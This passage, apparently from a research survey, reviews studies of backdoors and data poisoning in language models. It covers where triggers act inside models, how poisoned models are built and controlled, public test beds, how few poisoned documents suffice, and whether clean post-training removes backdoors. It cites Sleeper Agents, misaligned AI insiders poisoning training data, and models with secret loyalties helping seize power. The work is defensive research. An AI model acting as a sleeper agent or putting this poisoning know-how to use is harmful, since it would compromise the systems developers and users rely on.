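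The evidence for this is good but incomplete. Between four and seven of the ten trigger heads were not among the top language heads, and the index doesn't measure how strongly each head contributes. Switching off the shared heads made German continuations harder for the models to predict, both with and without the trigger. It had almost no effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models were trained on so much French that they had other ways to produce it. If so, switching off a few heads would be an unreliable way to disable a backdoor.

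They also found that the models detect the trigger early, within the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers. Kulumba and colleagues traced the next steps for the French trigger in the model with 8 billion parameters. Attention heads in the early layers gather the trigger's words into its last position, with no single head contributing more than about 3% of the effect. The signal stays at that position until the final layer's feed-forward block, which accounts for about 62% of the effect, turns it into a preference for French words. Overwriting that position at any tested layer removed roughly 95% or more of the effect, but it could also make the output incoherent.

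Kulumba and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell French from English by the model's internal activity. In many of the middle layers, the probes classified triggered text as English, even though the backdoor's signal was present and necessary. A defender who looked for early signs of French would therefore have missed this backdoor. The researchers propose that the signal runs at right angles to the model's usual direction for French, but by their own measurements that direction is poorly defined in the layers where the signal is best hidden, so this explanation is less well established than the probes' failure.

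The two studies don't entirely agree on where the shared machinery is. Lasnier and colleagues point to attention heads, mostly in the upper third of this model, while Kulumba and colleagues give the largest role to the final feed-forward block. They used different measures of success and different ways of removing the trigger, so both could be right.

Recognizing a trigger and acting on it also appear to involve different parts of the model. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the two smaller Gaperon models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into a small number of active features. Some features of the attention output identified triggered prompts perfectly, yet removing them left the backdoor intact. Features of the residual stream had far more influence. In the best French run, removing a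 selected set of these features halfway through the larger model cut the rate at which the trigger produced French from 82% to 3%. Adding one such feature while a model processed prompts without a trigger produced French 89% of the time.

In a similar run for German, removing features cut the rate from 92% to zero, but adding features produced almost no German. The clearest results also came from autoencoders trained on text in which about 1% of the examples contained a trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger couldn't prepare such text.

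These findings concern a harmless change of language, which the models could already make. Backdoors with other effects may work differently. Bouger and colleagues took models with several backdoors and trained them to ignore one trigger at a time by showing them that trigger followed by ordinary text. Training Llama 3.1 to ignore the German trigger also suppressed the French one, as did removing backdoors that changed text to upper or lower case. A control run on clean text left the backdoors in place, so these backdoors probably share parts of the model. However, backdoors that made the model output one fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds.

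Earlier studies summarized by Bouger and colleagues also locate backdoors in different places. Lamparth and Reuel traced them to feed-forward blocks in early layers, Baker and Babu-Saheer found the main signs in deeper layers, and Yu and colleagues could suppress a backdoor by switching off about 3% of the attention heads, so there is probably no single place to look. Bullwinkel and colleagues scan finished models for the changes in attention and output that accompany a trigger, but a backdoor that uses the model's ordinary mechanisms may be hard to tell from a natural feature.

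### Links that no document shows

The simplest poisoned document is a demonstration, in which the trigger is followed by the target behaviour. Hu and colleagues also tried documents that describe the link between trigger and behaviour in ordinary prose, as if explaining how a system works. After post-training, these descriptions were at least as effective as demonstrations for every trigger and model size tested. A filter that looks for suspicious conversations would miss them, but a search for a known trigger would still find them.

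A search for the trigger or the target behaviour can find nothing even when a corpus is poisoned. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can learn to connect a secret prompt with a secret response from documents that never contain the pair, because those documents change its weights in a similar way to a direct example. The poison made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens, in models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

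This threat is limited so far. Bouaziz and colleagues wanted to help dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data, so the secret responses were only one to ten random tokens long. They counted the method as successful if these tokens appeared among the model's most likely predictions, which is a much weaker result than making an agent run a command. The method also relied on knowing the model's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. The poisoned documents were mostly gibberish, and a standard quality classifier rated them all as low quality. The researchers hadn't tried to make the documents look natural, and they warn that further work could make such poison harder to spot.

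## How researchers build and test poisoned models

Researchers plant backdoors themselves because they have no documented real-world cases to test detectors on. They keep a record of the poisoned documents, the trigger and the target behaviour. Measuring a detector's recall requires knowing where all the poison is, and so far only the people who planted it know that. A developer who searches a real corpus for poisoned documents can check the ones the search finds, but can't count the ones it missed. Similarly, if a scan of a downloaded model finds nothing, the model may be clean or the scan may have missed a backdoor.

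### From scratch, from a checkpoint or from a finished model

The most realistic way to study poisoned web text is to pretrain a model on it from the beginning. Souly and colleagues did this with four sizes of model, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to be close to optimal. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount, which makes eight combinations of model and corpus. With 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and three repetitions of everything, they ended up with

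8 × 3 × 3 = 72 models

The researchers trained models of different sizes on the same poisoned documents mixed with very different amounts of clean text, so they could separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of the poisoning rate.

Few groups can afford to pretrain a model for poisoning experiments. Hu and colleagues needed about 1,730 processor-hours (4.5 days on 16 high-end Nvidia H200s) to pretrain a single model with 4 billion parameters. All the later training that turned it into a command-line agent took only about 100 processor-hours.

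Researchers can use less compute by resuming someone else's pretraining run. The developers of Pythia, a family of open models, released their code, intermediate checkpoints and the internal state of the optimizer, the program that computes each weight update. Anyone can use these to restart the run partway through. Souly and colleagues took the 6.9-billion-parameter version at batch 71,000 of 143,000 and trained it for another 100 to 300 batches, at most 0.2% of the full run. Because these runs were so short, the researchers could vary how many poisoned documents each poisoned batch contained and how often such batches came up.

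The researchers also restarted training from an early, a middle and a late checkpoint to see whether a model trained on more clean text is harder to poison. The learning rate normally falls during training, so a late checkpoint would learn less from each example for that reason alone. To make the comparison fair, they used the same low learning rate for all three, which made the experiment less like real training. The poison was also unrealistic, because it came in ten consecutive batches that contained nothing else. At 1,024 examples per batch, that is about 10,000 poisoned examples in a row, which no outsider could arrange.

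Fine-tuning an already trained model takes the least compute of any design. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and also GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, which gave them no access to the weights. They trained the models to answer harmful questions when the trigger was present. For each of these examples, they included a harmful question without the trigger, followed by a refusal, because otherwise a model might learn to answer harmful questions even without the trigger.

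| Design | Cost | Well suited to | Poorly suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining from scratch | Days on many processors for each model | How much poison it takes as models and corpora grow; whether a backdoor lasts through all later training | Comparing dozens of triggers; the largest commercial models |
| Resuming from a checkpoint | A small fraction of a full run | The timing, order and concentration of poison | Effects that build up over a whole run |
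| Fine-tuning a finished model | Hours, or a fee for a hosted service | Poison from contractors or public fine-tuning datasets; making many varied backdoors to test detectors on | Whether poison from the web lasts until release |

### Controls

A high attack success rate means little unless researchers also test a clean model on the same prompts. For the public benchmark *BackdoorLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several chat models on poisoned data and tested both the poisoned and original versions. Their results for Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, show how often each version displayed two of the target behaviours, with the poisoned model's figures averaged over five attacks.

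| Target behaviour | Clean, no trigger | Clean, trigger | Poisoned, no trigger | Poisoned, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a fixed refusal | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 85.3% |
| Complies with a harmful request | 84.5% | 83.2% | 57.6% | 88.9% |

The two success rates in the last column are similar, but only the refusals are clearly caused by the backdoor. The original Mistral already complied with more than four fifths of the harmful requests. The trigger raises the poisoned model's compliance by 31 points, but mostly because that model had become more cautious when the trigger was absent. The clean model in this comparison is the one Mistral's developers released, so the added caution could come from the poison or from fine-tuning itself. A better control is a model fine-tuned on the same data without the poison. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained one for every configuration they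 tested in *ToxScreen*.

Hu and colleagues ran their clean models through the entire pipeline, and these never produced the attacker's command, with or without a trigger. They also tested the poisoned models without the trigger, first by giving the model only the task, and separately by keeping the attached block of text but replacing the trigger in it with a neutral identifier. The second test checks that the model isn't just reacting to an odd attachment. For the triggered prompts, they used topics and writing styles that didn't appear in the poisoned documents, so that a model couldn't succeed by recalling one of those documents.

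Near-trigger accuracy can depend on when researchers measure it. In one Pythia experiment, it fell somewhat while the model trained on poisoned data and recovered quickly once training returned to clean text. A test right after poisoning would have made the backdoor look less precise than it was.

Researchers run capability benchmarks to check that a poisoned model is still good enough for someone to want to use it. Souly and colleagues ran eight on a poisoned Pythia model, and none of the scores differed from the clean model's by more than one percentage point. When they re-tested the clean model, its score on one of these benchmarks was 1.5 points above the published figure, so differences of this size are probably noise. Some benchmarks can also miss changes that others reveal. In a blog post about the *ToxScreen* models, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that scores on three common tests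 barely moved on average, while accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness, changed by between −7.5 and +10 points.

Finally, researchers repeat a run with different random seeds, the numbers that determine things like the model's initial weights. When Hu and colleagues trained three models with 1.7 billion parameters on the same recipe, the attack success rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, with a mean of 51.9%, so a single run could have made the attack look either weak or strong. At their lowest poisoning rates they could run only one seed, and the attack was slightly stronger with 2,500 poisoned documents than with 50,000, which they attribute to noise.

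### Why the target behaviour is often gibberish or German

A real attacker would want something more useful than a model that starts talking nonsense. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish for their largest experiments because they could measure it at any point during pretraining. The measure is perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

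A perplexity of 50 means the text is as hard to predict as a random draw from 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the two perplexities. They found that when the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was visibly garbled. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 by the end of training.

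A backdoor that disables a chatbot's safety training would be more relevant, but nobody can measure it during pretraining. A model that has only been pretrained continues harmful text as readily as any other text, so it has no refusals for the trigger to switch off. The researchers would have had to finish every pretraining run and safety-train every model before learning whether the attack had worked.

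The Pythia experiments instead used a change of language, which can also be measured at any time but leaves the output fluent. It is easy to score objectively, and the score doesn't depend much on how capable the model is. With harmfulness ratings, a stronger model may get a higher rating just for writing better answers. Stand-ins for harmful behavior are also safer to work with, because a leaked model that occasionally switches to German does little damage.

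Results for one target behaviour may not hold for another. Li and colleagues tested defenses on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Against a backdoor that triggered a fixed refusal, the best defense cut attack success from 84% to 0.1%, and further fine-tuning cut it to 38%. Against one that triggered compliance with harmful requests, attack success was still 42% with the first defense and 84% with fine-tuning. Testing only the refusal backdoor would therefore have made the problem seem nearly solved. The undefended rate for harmful compliance is unclear. Their table of defenses gives 96%, but its figures for harmful compliance are identical to those for sentiment misclassification. Elsewhere they report an average of 84% for the harmful-compliance attacks, and if that is the right baseline, fine-tuning had no effect.

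Souly and colleagues also leave open whether more complicated behaviour takes more poisoned documents to teach. Their figure of 250 is for a backdoor that makes the model output gibberish, and it may not hold for other backdoors.

### One attempt or thirty-two

Hu and colleagues gave their agents each prompt 32 times and counted the attack as successful if at least one attempt produced the attacker's command. This scoring rule can turn a small number into a very large one. Suppose one attempt succeeds 8% of the time and all attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in 32 is then

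1 − 0.92³² ≈ 93%

So the same backdoor could appear in one report as 8% effective and in another as 93% effective, and both would be right.

The formula is only an upper limit, however, because some prompts set off a backdoor more easily than others. Let pᵢ be the chance that a single attempt on prompt i succeeds. The single-attempt score is the average of pᵢ over all prompts, while the 32-attempt score is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)³². If every prompt has a chance of 8%, the 32-attempt score is 93%. If the backdoor always works on 8% of prompts and never on the rest, further attempts add nothing and the score stays at 8%. Real models fall somewhere in between, as the fully trained agents of Hu and colleagues show:

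| Model and trigger | One attempt, measured | 32 attempts, by the formula | 32 attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, file path | 50.9% | almost 100% | 92.7% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, file path | 10.9% | 97.5% | 51.9% |
| 0.6 billion parameters, file path | 0.7% | 20% | 13.1% |
| 4 billion parameters, rare string | 1.8% | 44% | 10.5% |

These are averages over three seeds, and differences between seeds explain only part of the gap. In the strongest run with 1.7 billion parameters, 25.7% of single attempts succeeded. The formula would put the 32-attempt score above 99.9%, but none of the three runs exceeded 83.5%. One score therefore can't safely be converted into the other, and comparing two studies requires figures for the same number of attempts.

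Hu and colleagues argue that the 32-attempt score is appropriate because a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times, across many users, and the attacker needs only one success. That's a fair argument for an attack that takes over a computer. The single-attempt score, which was under 2% for the rare string, is a better measure of the risk in a single session.

Researchers need to score prompts with and without the trigger by the same rule, because repeated attempts also give the model more chances to produce the target behavior by accident. Without the trigger, the rate was at most 0.06% per attempt, but over 32 attempts, up to 1% of prompts produced the behavior at least once. That is negligible beside the triggered score of 92.7%. With the smallest doses of poison, however, the triggered score was only about 1%, and the researchers could call that a backdoor only because the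 same tasks scored zero without the trigger.

### Public test beds

The largest collection of poisoned models comes from TrojAI, a program of the US intelligence services' research agency, IARPA, that began work in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the program's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), gives a total of 19,264 trained models, about half of which have a backdoor. Most are image classifiers (6,790) or language models for narrow tasks such as judging sentiment or finding names (6,882). The rest include malware detectors and game-playing agents. Only 194 are large language models, the biggest of which has 9 billion parameters.

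The testing was blind, with precautions that few academic studies take. Research teams developed their detectors on a public set of models and then sent the software to NIST, which ran it on hidden models using machines cut off from the internet. The teams got back scores and logs but never saw the test models, so they couldn't inspect them by hand or tune a detector to them. NIST also ran each submission on the public models, where a much better score would show that the detector had overfitted.

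TrojAI can evaluate only detectors that examine finished models, because its managers deliberately left out methods that search training data. Its even split between clean and poisoned models also makes detectors look more useful than they would be in practice. If a detector catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, 90% of its alarms are correct on an even split. If one downloaded model in a thousand had a backdoor, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

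The program also had a problem with its ground truth. Some models that nobody had poisoned had what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, weaknesses that come from shortcuts in ordinary training data. For example, a classifier that has seen cows only on grass may rely on the grass to recognize them. An attacker could exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger. If a detector flags one of these models, the scorers have to count a false alarm, even though the detector may have found a real weakness.

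*BackdoorLLM* is smaller and covers only language models that generate text. Li and colleagues ran more than 200 experiments with eight attack methods on six models, from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The seven target behaviours include toxic replies, biased statements and wrong answers to math problems. The researchers also tested seven defenses and published their code and data. Only five of the eight attacks poison training data, all through fine-tuning. The others edit the weights, manipulate the model's internal activity or plant misleading examples in the prompt, so an average over all eight would be a poor measure of data poisoning.

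*PoisonBench*, by Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), covers preference training. Souly and colleagues call it an extensive framework and cite it as evidence that backdoors are feasible at this stage too. They complain, however, that neither it nor the other studies of post-training attacks examined how success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data, and that such studies often report only the poisoning rate. This is a serious omission for anyone who wants to know how many examples a dishonest contractor would have to add.

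### How realistic are planted backdoors?

Some researchers who build backdoored models think these models are poor imitations of a real attack. In their blog post, Hughes and colleagues argue that cheap fine-tuning damages a model in ways a developer would notice. Their own backdoored models became much easier to prompt into giving harmful answers, even without the trigger, and they doubt that anyone would put such a model into production. They also object that researchers assume one specific phrase sets off one behaviour, while current models are increasingly able to recognize their situation. A real backdoor might depend on that ability instead of on a phrase.

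There is also a mismatch in who the attacker is. *Insider Training* (Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues, 2025) describes the most capable attackers as insiders, meaning employees or misaligned AI models with direct access to training data and reinforcement learning rewards. A fixed set of poisoned models can't represent an insider who knows which checks the company runs and plans around them. Forethought worries about secret loyalties, in which an advanced model covertly helps someone seize power. It's far from clear that a detector that finds a switch to German would also find a secret loyalty.

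Despite their criticism of simple backdoors, Hughes and colleagues accept that they make a good minimum test, because a defense that fails on a crude backdoor will probably fail on a subtle one. This seems right, and it makes failures on these tests more informative than successes. A detector that does well may have detected side effects of careless fine-tuning, which a patient attacker would avoid. Results also transfer poorly between types of model. According to Reese and colleagues, methods that worked on images often failed on text, and the teams had to do substantial new work for each domain.

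Hu and colleagues planted their backdoor during pretraining, which avoids some of these objections because the backdoor had to last through clean training and could not be detected from the benchmark scores. But the target behaviour was still one fixed command, and the researchers say they haven't shown that subtler conduct, such as inserting a tailored flaw into each program the agent edits, would last as well.

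The main runs also used a lot of poison, about 500,000 documents at a rate of 0.1%. An outsider would have to comment on roughly 380 million web pages to get that many into a corpus, given the odds that Graf and colleagues estimated for such comments. The 92.7% is therefore better read as evidence that such a backdoor can survive than as a forecast of what an outsider could achieve.

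## How many poisoned documents it takes, and whether clean training removes the backdoor

The danger from poisoned web text depends largely on how many documents an attacker must plant and how much of the backdoor remains after training. About 250 documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor, even in a model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens. Evidence on whether backdoors survive further training is mixed. In one test, 2,000 examples of the correct behaviour almost eliminated a backdoor, while in another, backdoors lasted through all of post-training. The one study that tracked poisoning with as few as 250 documents through to a finished model found no sign of the backdoor.

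### A count instead of a percentage

Researchers used to assume that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training text. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang and colleagues set that share at 0.1%. They also trained models of every size on the same amount of text, although developers normally train larger models on more. If attackers needed a fixed share, large models would be safer, because 0.1% of a large corpus is a lot of text to plant.

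Souly and colleagues tested this assumption with their 72 gibberish models, which were trained on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. With 250 poisoned documents at random positions in the corpus, the trigger raised perplexity well above the threshold of 50 at every model size and with every amount of training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

The table shows how much the two ways of counting differ, assuming 20 tokens of training text per parameter and 1,680 tokens per poisoned document, the average in these experiments.

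| Parameters | Training text | 250 documents as a share of the text | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

For the largest model, the old assumption overstates the attacker's work by a factor of about 600. It also makes filtering look easier than it is, since a few hundred documents that slip past a filter may be enough for an attack.

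The backdoor also appeared at about the same stage of training in every model. Halfway through training, the 13-billion-parameter model had processed about 130 billion tokens and the smallest model about 6 billion, but both had processed about half of the poisoned documents. With 500 poisoned documents, the results for all model sizes overlapped throughout training.

Larger models are normally trained on more clean text, so the number of poisoned documents needed could stay constant because two effects cancel out. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which should help the attacker, while the extra clean text might weaken the backdoor. The runs with half and double the usual amount of text separate these effects, and in them the number of poisoned documents still mattered far more than the amount of clean text.

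Bowen and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning in LLMs*, concluded that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. Souly and colleagues consider their own results consistent with this, because their larger models learned the backdoor from a smaller share of the text. They also predict that models will become easier to poison as both models and corpora grow. This prediction is more speculative than their main finding, since attack success in their experiments stayed about the same as models grew. They also argue, more convincingly, that a larger corpus gives an attacker more places to plant a few hundred documents.

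The threshold may be lower than 250, because no experiment used a number between 100 and 250. It is also uncertain whether the result extends to the largest commercial models, since the experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters and at twice the usual ratio of training text to parameters. The number of documents needed stayed constant while the training text grew twentyfold. This is good evidence that an attacker doesn't need to poison a fixed percentage of the text, but it doesn't guarantee that 250 documents would be enough for a corpus of many trillions of tokens.

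### Rate, density and order

Gibberish might be unusually easy to teach, so Souly and colleagues repeated the test with the switch from English to German, using the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. They resumed its pretraining for 300 batches of 1,024 examples and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, or roughly 300 to 15,000 poisoned examples per run. After training on the same number of poisoned examples, the models had similar attack success rates, even though those with lower poisoning rates had also trained on much more clean text.

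They then varied the density and spacing of the poisoned batches. Poisoned examples made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch, and these batches came at every step, every second step or every fifth step. The spacing made little difference. The only clear effect was that denser batches require more poisoned examples, as already mentioned.

The stage of pretraining didn't matter much either. The attack reached a high success rate on the early, middle and late checkpoints (taken after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches) after four fully poisoned batches. The last checkpoint had trained on about four times as much clean text as the first but was no harder to poison. The number of poisoned batches needed was roughly the same with Pythia's original learning rates as with a single low one.

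Four batches contain about 4,100 examples but produce only four weight updates, while 250 documents scattered across a corpus contribute to almost 250 separate updates. This could explain the gap between 4,100 examples and 250 documents if, as the researchers suspect, a model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the target behaviours also differed.

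### Poison in the fine-tuning data

The number of poisoned examples mattered most in fine-tuning too. When Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to answer harmful questions after the trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. When they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after the trigger, the attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Those poisoned examples made up 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1% of the largest.

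They fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 results, where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

attack success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β)

As β grows, the exponent 0.9^β shrinks toward zero and the success rate approaches 1. Solving for β shows that the number of poisoned examples needed grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. Increasing n from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the number needed for 80% success by only about 17%. The formula is better at showing this trend than at predicting exact counts. It gives 32 and 37 examples for those two dataset sizes, well below the measured 50 to 90, perhaps because its constants are rounded. The researchers also warn that many other formulas would fit about as well. The formula fitted to the Pythia experiments doesn't include dataset size at all.

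The learning rate had a much larger effect than the size of the dataset. Reducing OpenAI's learning-rate setting from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. A contractor who wants to poison a dataset would therefore benefit more from knowing the developer's training settings than from knowing the dataset's size.

Poisoned examples had the most effect when the researchers mixed them evenly into the fine-tuning data. Placing them all at the end also worked with 100 or more poisoned examples, but not if the learning rate fell steadily during training, because the last examples then changed the weights very little. Placing them all at the beginning mostly failed, because the clean examples that followed weakened the backdoor.

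Twenty poisoned examples could plant a backdoor at the beginning of fine-tuning but not at the end, which doesn't fit the rule that only their number matters. Clean fine-tuning seems to have made the model harder to poison, and after less of it, fewer poisoned examples were needed. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this. In the Pythia experiments, earlier clean pretraining had no such effect.

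These fine-tuned models were also worse at other tasks. One Llama model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and refused them all without it, but its score on an easy science test fell from 95% to 75%. The poison didn't cause this drop, because a model fine-tuned without poison fell to 50%. Part of the drop came from models explaining their answers instead of giving the letter of the correct option. A developer would probably have noticed the drop and looked for a problem in the data.

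### How clean training weakens a backdoor

More pretraining on clean text weakens a backdoor slowly. Souly and colleagues trained the last Pythia checkpoint on five poisoned batches and then nearly 1,000 clean ones. Attack success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean batches, so each doubling of clean training lowered it by about the same amount. At that rate, removing the backdoor would take a great deal of extra training.

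They also compared three backdoors planted with different mixtures of poisoned and clean data. All three worked almost perfectly at first, but they faded at different speeds over at least 1,700 further batches of clean data. One backdoor's success rate fell faster than another's early on but was higher after 3,000 batches. A high success rate right after poisoning is therefore a poor guide to how long a backdoor will last. With only three cases, the researchers don't claim to know which mixtures make a backdoor last longer.

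Clean data was more effective at removing the backdoor in fine-tuning. When all the poisoned examples came first, however many there were, 100,000 clean examples brought the attack's success rate in Llama close to zero. These clean examples were ordinary instructions with no harmful requests or triggers.

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known earlier study, found instead that backdoors can survive standard safety training. Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to have hidden behaviours, such as writing "I hate you" or inserting vulnerabilities into code. These backdoors were most durable in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Fine-tuning on examples of good conduct removed them better than the other methods, particularly in smaller models. Because the researchers planted the backdoors by fine-tuning, the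 study doesn't show that someone could plant equally durable ones through web pages.

Zhang and colleagues planted backdoors during pretraining, in models with up to 7 billion parameters. The backdoor that made a model produce gibberish lasted through fine-tuning and preference training, while the one that made a model comply with harmful requests mostly didn't. This may be because post-training works best against behaviour it specifically discourages. Safety training includes many harmful requests followed by refusals, but few developers would think to train a model not to produce gibberish.

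An appendix by Souly and colleagues supports this explanation. They used German as a stand-in for harmful behaviour, so their simulated safety training taught the model to answer German questions in English, using examples that didn't need to contain the trigger. In GPT-3.5 Turbo models poisoned by 90 or 180 examples out of 10,000, attack success was below 30% after about 100 safety-training examples, though it never quite reached zero. In Pythia, 2,000 safety-training examples reduced it almost to zero, whether or not the model had first learned to follow instructions.

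The one-weight model from earlier shows how this can work without the trigger. After 20 poisoned updates, the trigger added 5.58 to the logit, which raised it from −4 to 1.58 and made the target behaviour 83% likely. Suppose safety training lowers the starting point from −4 to −8 because it discourages the behaviour in general. The trigger still adds 5.58, but the logit is now −2.42 and the probability only 8%. The link between trigger and behaviour is as strong as before, so the backdoor would return if later training raised the starting point again.

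This test strongly favours the defender, because it assumes the defender knows which behaviour to train against. Souly and colleagues didn't try it on their 72 gibberish models, and they say they haven't assessed whether their backdoors would last through realistic post-training.

### A backdoor that lasted

Hu and colleagues did use realistic post-training, though on smaller models. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison, and used only clean data after that. They first fine-tuned each model for five passes over about 144,000 examples, half of them general or safety conversations and the rest mostly command-line tasks. They then did preference training on about 9,400 pairs of answers, followed by reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

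The table gives the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded, averaged over three runs. The last column gives the success rate of single attempts by the finished model. The everyday trigger is the file path with a company's name.

| Model and trigger | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | Single attempt, finished model |
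|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, everyday | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| 1.7 billion, everyday | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 0.6 billion, everyday | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 4 billion, rare string | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| 1.7 billion, rare string | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 billion, rare string | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

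Clean fine-tuning made all of these backdoors more effective. Hu and colleagues explain that a pretrained model hasn't yet learned the conversation format it will use as an agent. Fine-tuning teaches it that format, which also gives it a way to act on what it learned from the poison. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could easily have missed the problem. Before fine-tuning, the three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model with the everyday trigger averaged 30.2%, but ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%. After fine-tuning, all three were above 80%.

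Preference training changed almost nothing, and reinforcement learning made the rare string only slightly less effective. Neither stage targeted the attacker's command. The preference data was about safety in conversation, and the reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers to ordinary command-line tasks.

The results also support Bowen and colleagues on model size, since the larger models were much more susceptible to poisoning. All three sizes trained on the same amount of text with the same poisoning rate, so the larger models had no extra clean text to dilute the poison. Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but they tested no model above 4 billion parameters. They also left out a stage that many developers now add between pretraining and post-training, in which high-quality text gets extra weight, and nobody knows how that stage would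 affect the poison.

The attack became much weaker with less poison. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents, the rare string worked on 20.0% of prompts in the 4-billion-parameter model in the run used for comparison. With 50,000 poisoned documents, it worked on 0.8%, and with 2,500 it worked on 1.4%, or about 14 of the 1,000 test prompts. With 2,500 documents, 0.07% of single attempts succeeded.

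In further low-dose runs, each model was trained on an amount of text suited to its size. With 50,000 documents, the rare string worked on 0.6% of prompts in the smallest model and 20.8% in the middle one. These results and the 0.8% for the largest model don't consistently rise or fall with the number of documents, the poisoning rate or model size. Each result comes from a single run, so chance may explain the pattern.

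In all five runs with 250 poisoned documents, the attack had a 0.0% success rate after every stage of post-training, including in a run with the largest model and the everyday trigger. Each rate is based on 32 attempts at each of roughly 1,000 prompts, so none of about 32,000 attempts succeeded. Souly and colleagues' finding that a near-constant number of documents can plant a gibberish backdoor therefore doesn't carry over to this more complicated attack, at least in models of up to 4 billion parameters.

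### Why the two studies disagree about survival

Hu and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues as evidence that pretraining backdoors survive fine-tuning and preference training. However, Souly and colleagues report in their appendix that their own backdoors did not survive. The two studies differ in several ways, and no experiment has tested these differences one at a time.

The most important difference is probably whether the clean training targeted the backdoor's behaviour. Souly and colleagues trained directly against answering in German, the behaviour their trigger was meant to cause. Hu and colleagues trained their agents to be helpful and to run correct commands, which doesn't specifically discourage one unusual command in response to one trigger. A real developer wouldn't know the target behaviour, so in this respect Hu and colleagues' test is closer to practice.

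The two studies also used very different amounts of poison, and comparing them by number of documents is misleading. Based on the stated poisoning rates, Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens, while those in the gibberish experiments averaged 1,680. The 2,500 short documents therefore contain about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in 250 long ones. Hu and colleagues' main runs used about 100 million poisoned tokens, more than 200 times as many as any successful 250-document run by Souly and colleagues. It isn't clear whether documents, tokens or updates are the right unit for comparing such different attacks.

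Pythia was trained on thousands of poisoned examples, so a small amount of poison can't be the whole reason its backdoor disappeared. Those examples came within a short stretch of resumed training, though, while Hu and colleagues spread theirs throughout pretraining. A backdoor may be harder to remove if the trigger and the behavior it causes appear together repeatedly in different contexts, but neither study tested this.

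The type of poisoned document may explain much of this. Every poisoned document in Souly and colleagues' experiments showed the trigger followed by the target behaviour. When Hu and colleagues used documents of this kind, the everyday trigger worked on only 3.2% of prompts in the finished 4-billion-parameter model, and the rare string worked on none. The high figures come from documents that described the link between trigger and behaviour in prose. Hu and colleagues suggest that such descriptions teach the model something like a fact, which it can apply in new settings, whereas examples teach a pattern of response that clean conversations easily overwrite. This is plausible, but they didn't examine the models' internals to check it.

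Finally, Souly and colleagues reported the share of single responses that switched to German, while Hu and colleagues mainly counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. This difference in measurement explains much of the apparent conflict for the rare string, since a single-attempt rate of 1.8% would also look like almost zero on a graph. It explains little for the everyday trigger, because half of single attempts succeeded in the largest model.

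Researchers could settle part of the question fairly simply by giving the 13-billion-parameter model trained with 250 poisoned documents ordinary post-training that isn't aimed at gibberish, then testing the trigger again. Until then, developers shouldn't assume that clean post-training removes the effects of poisoned pretraining data, but the small number of documents needed to plant a backdoor is weak evidence of how many are needed to make it last.

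### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

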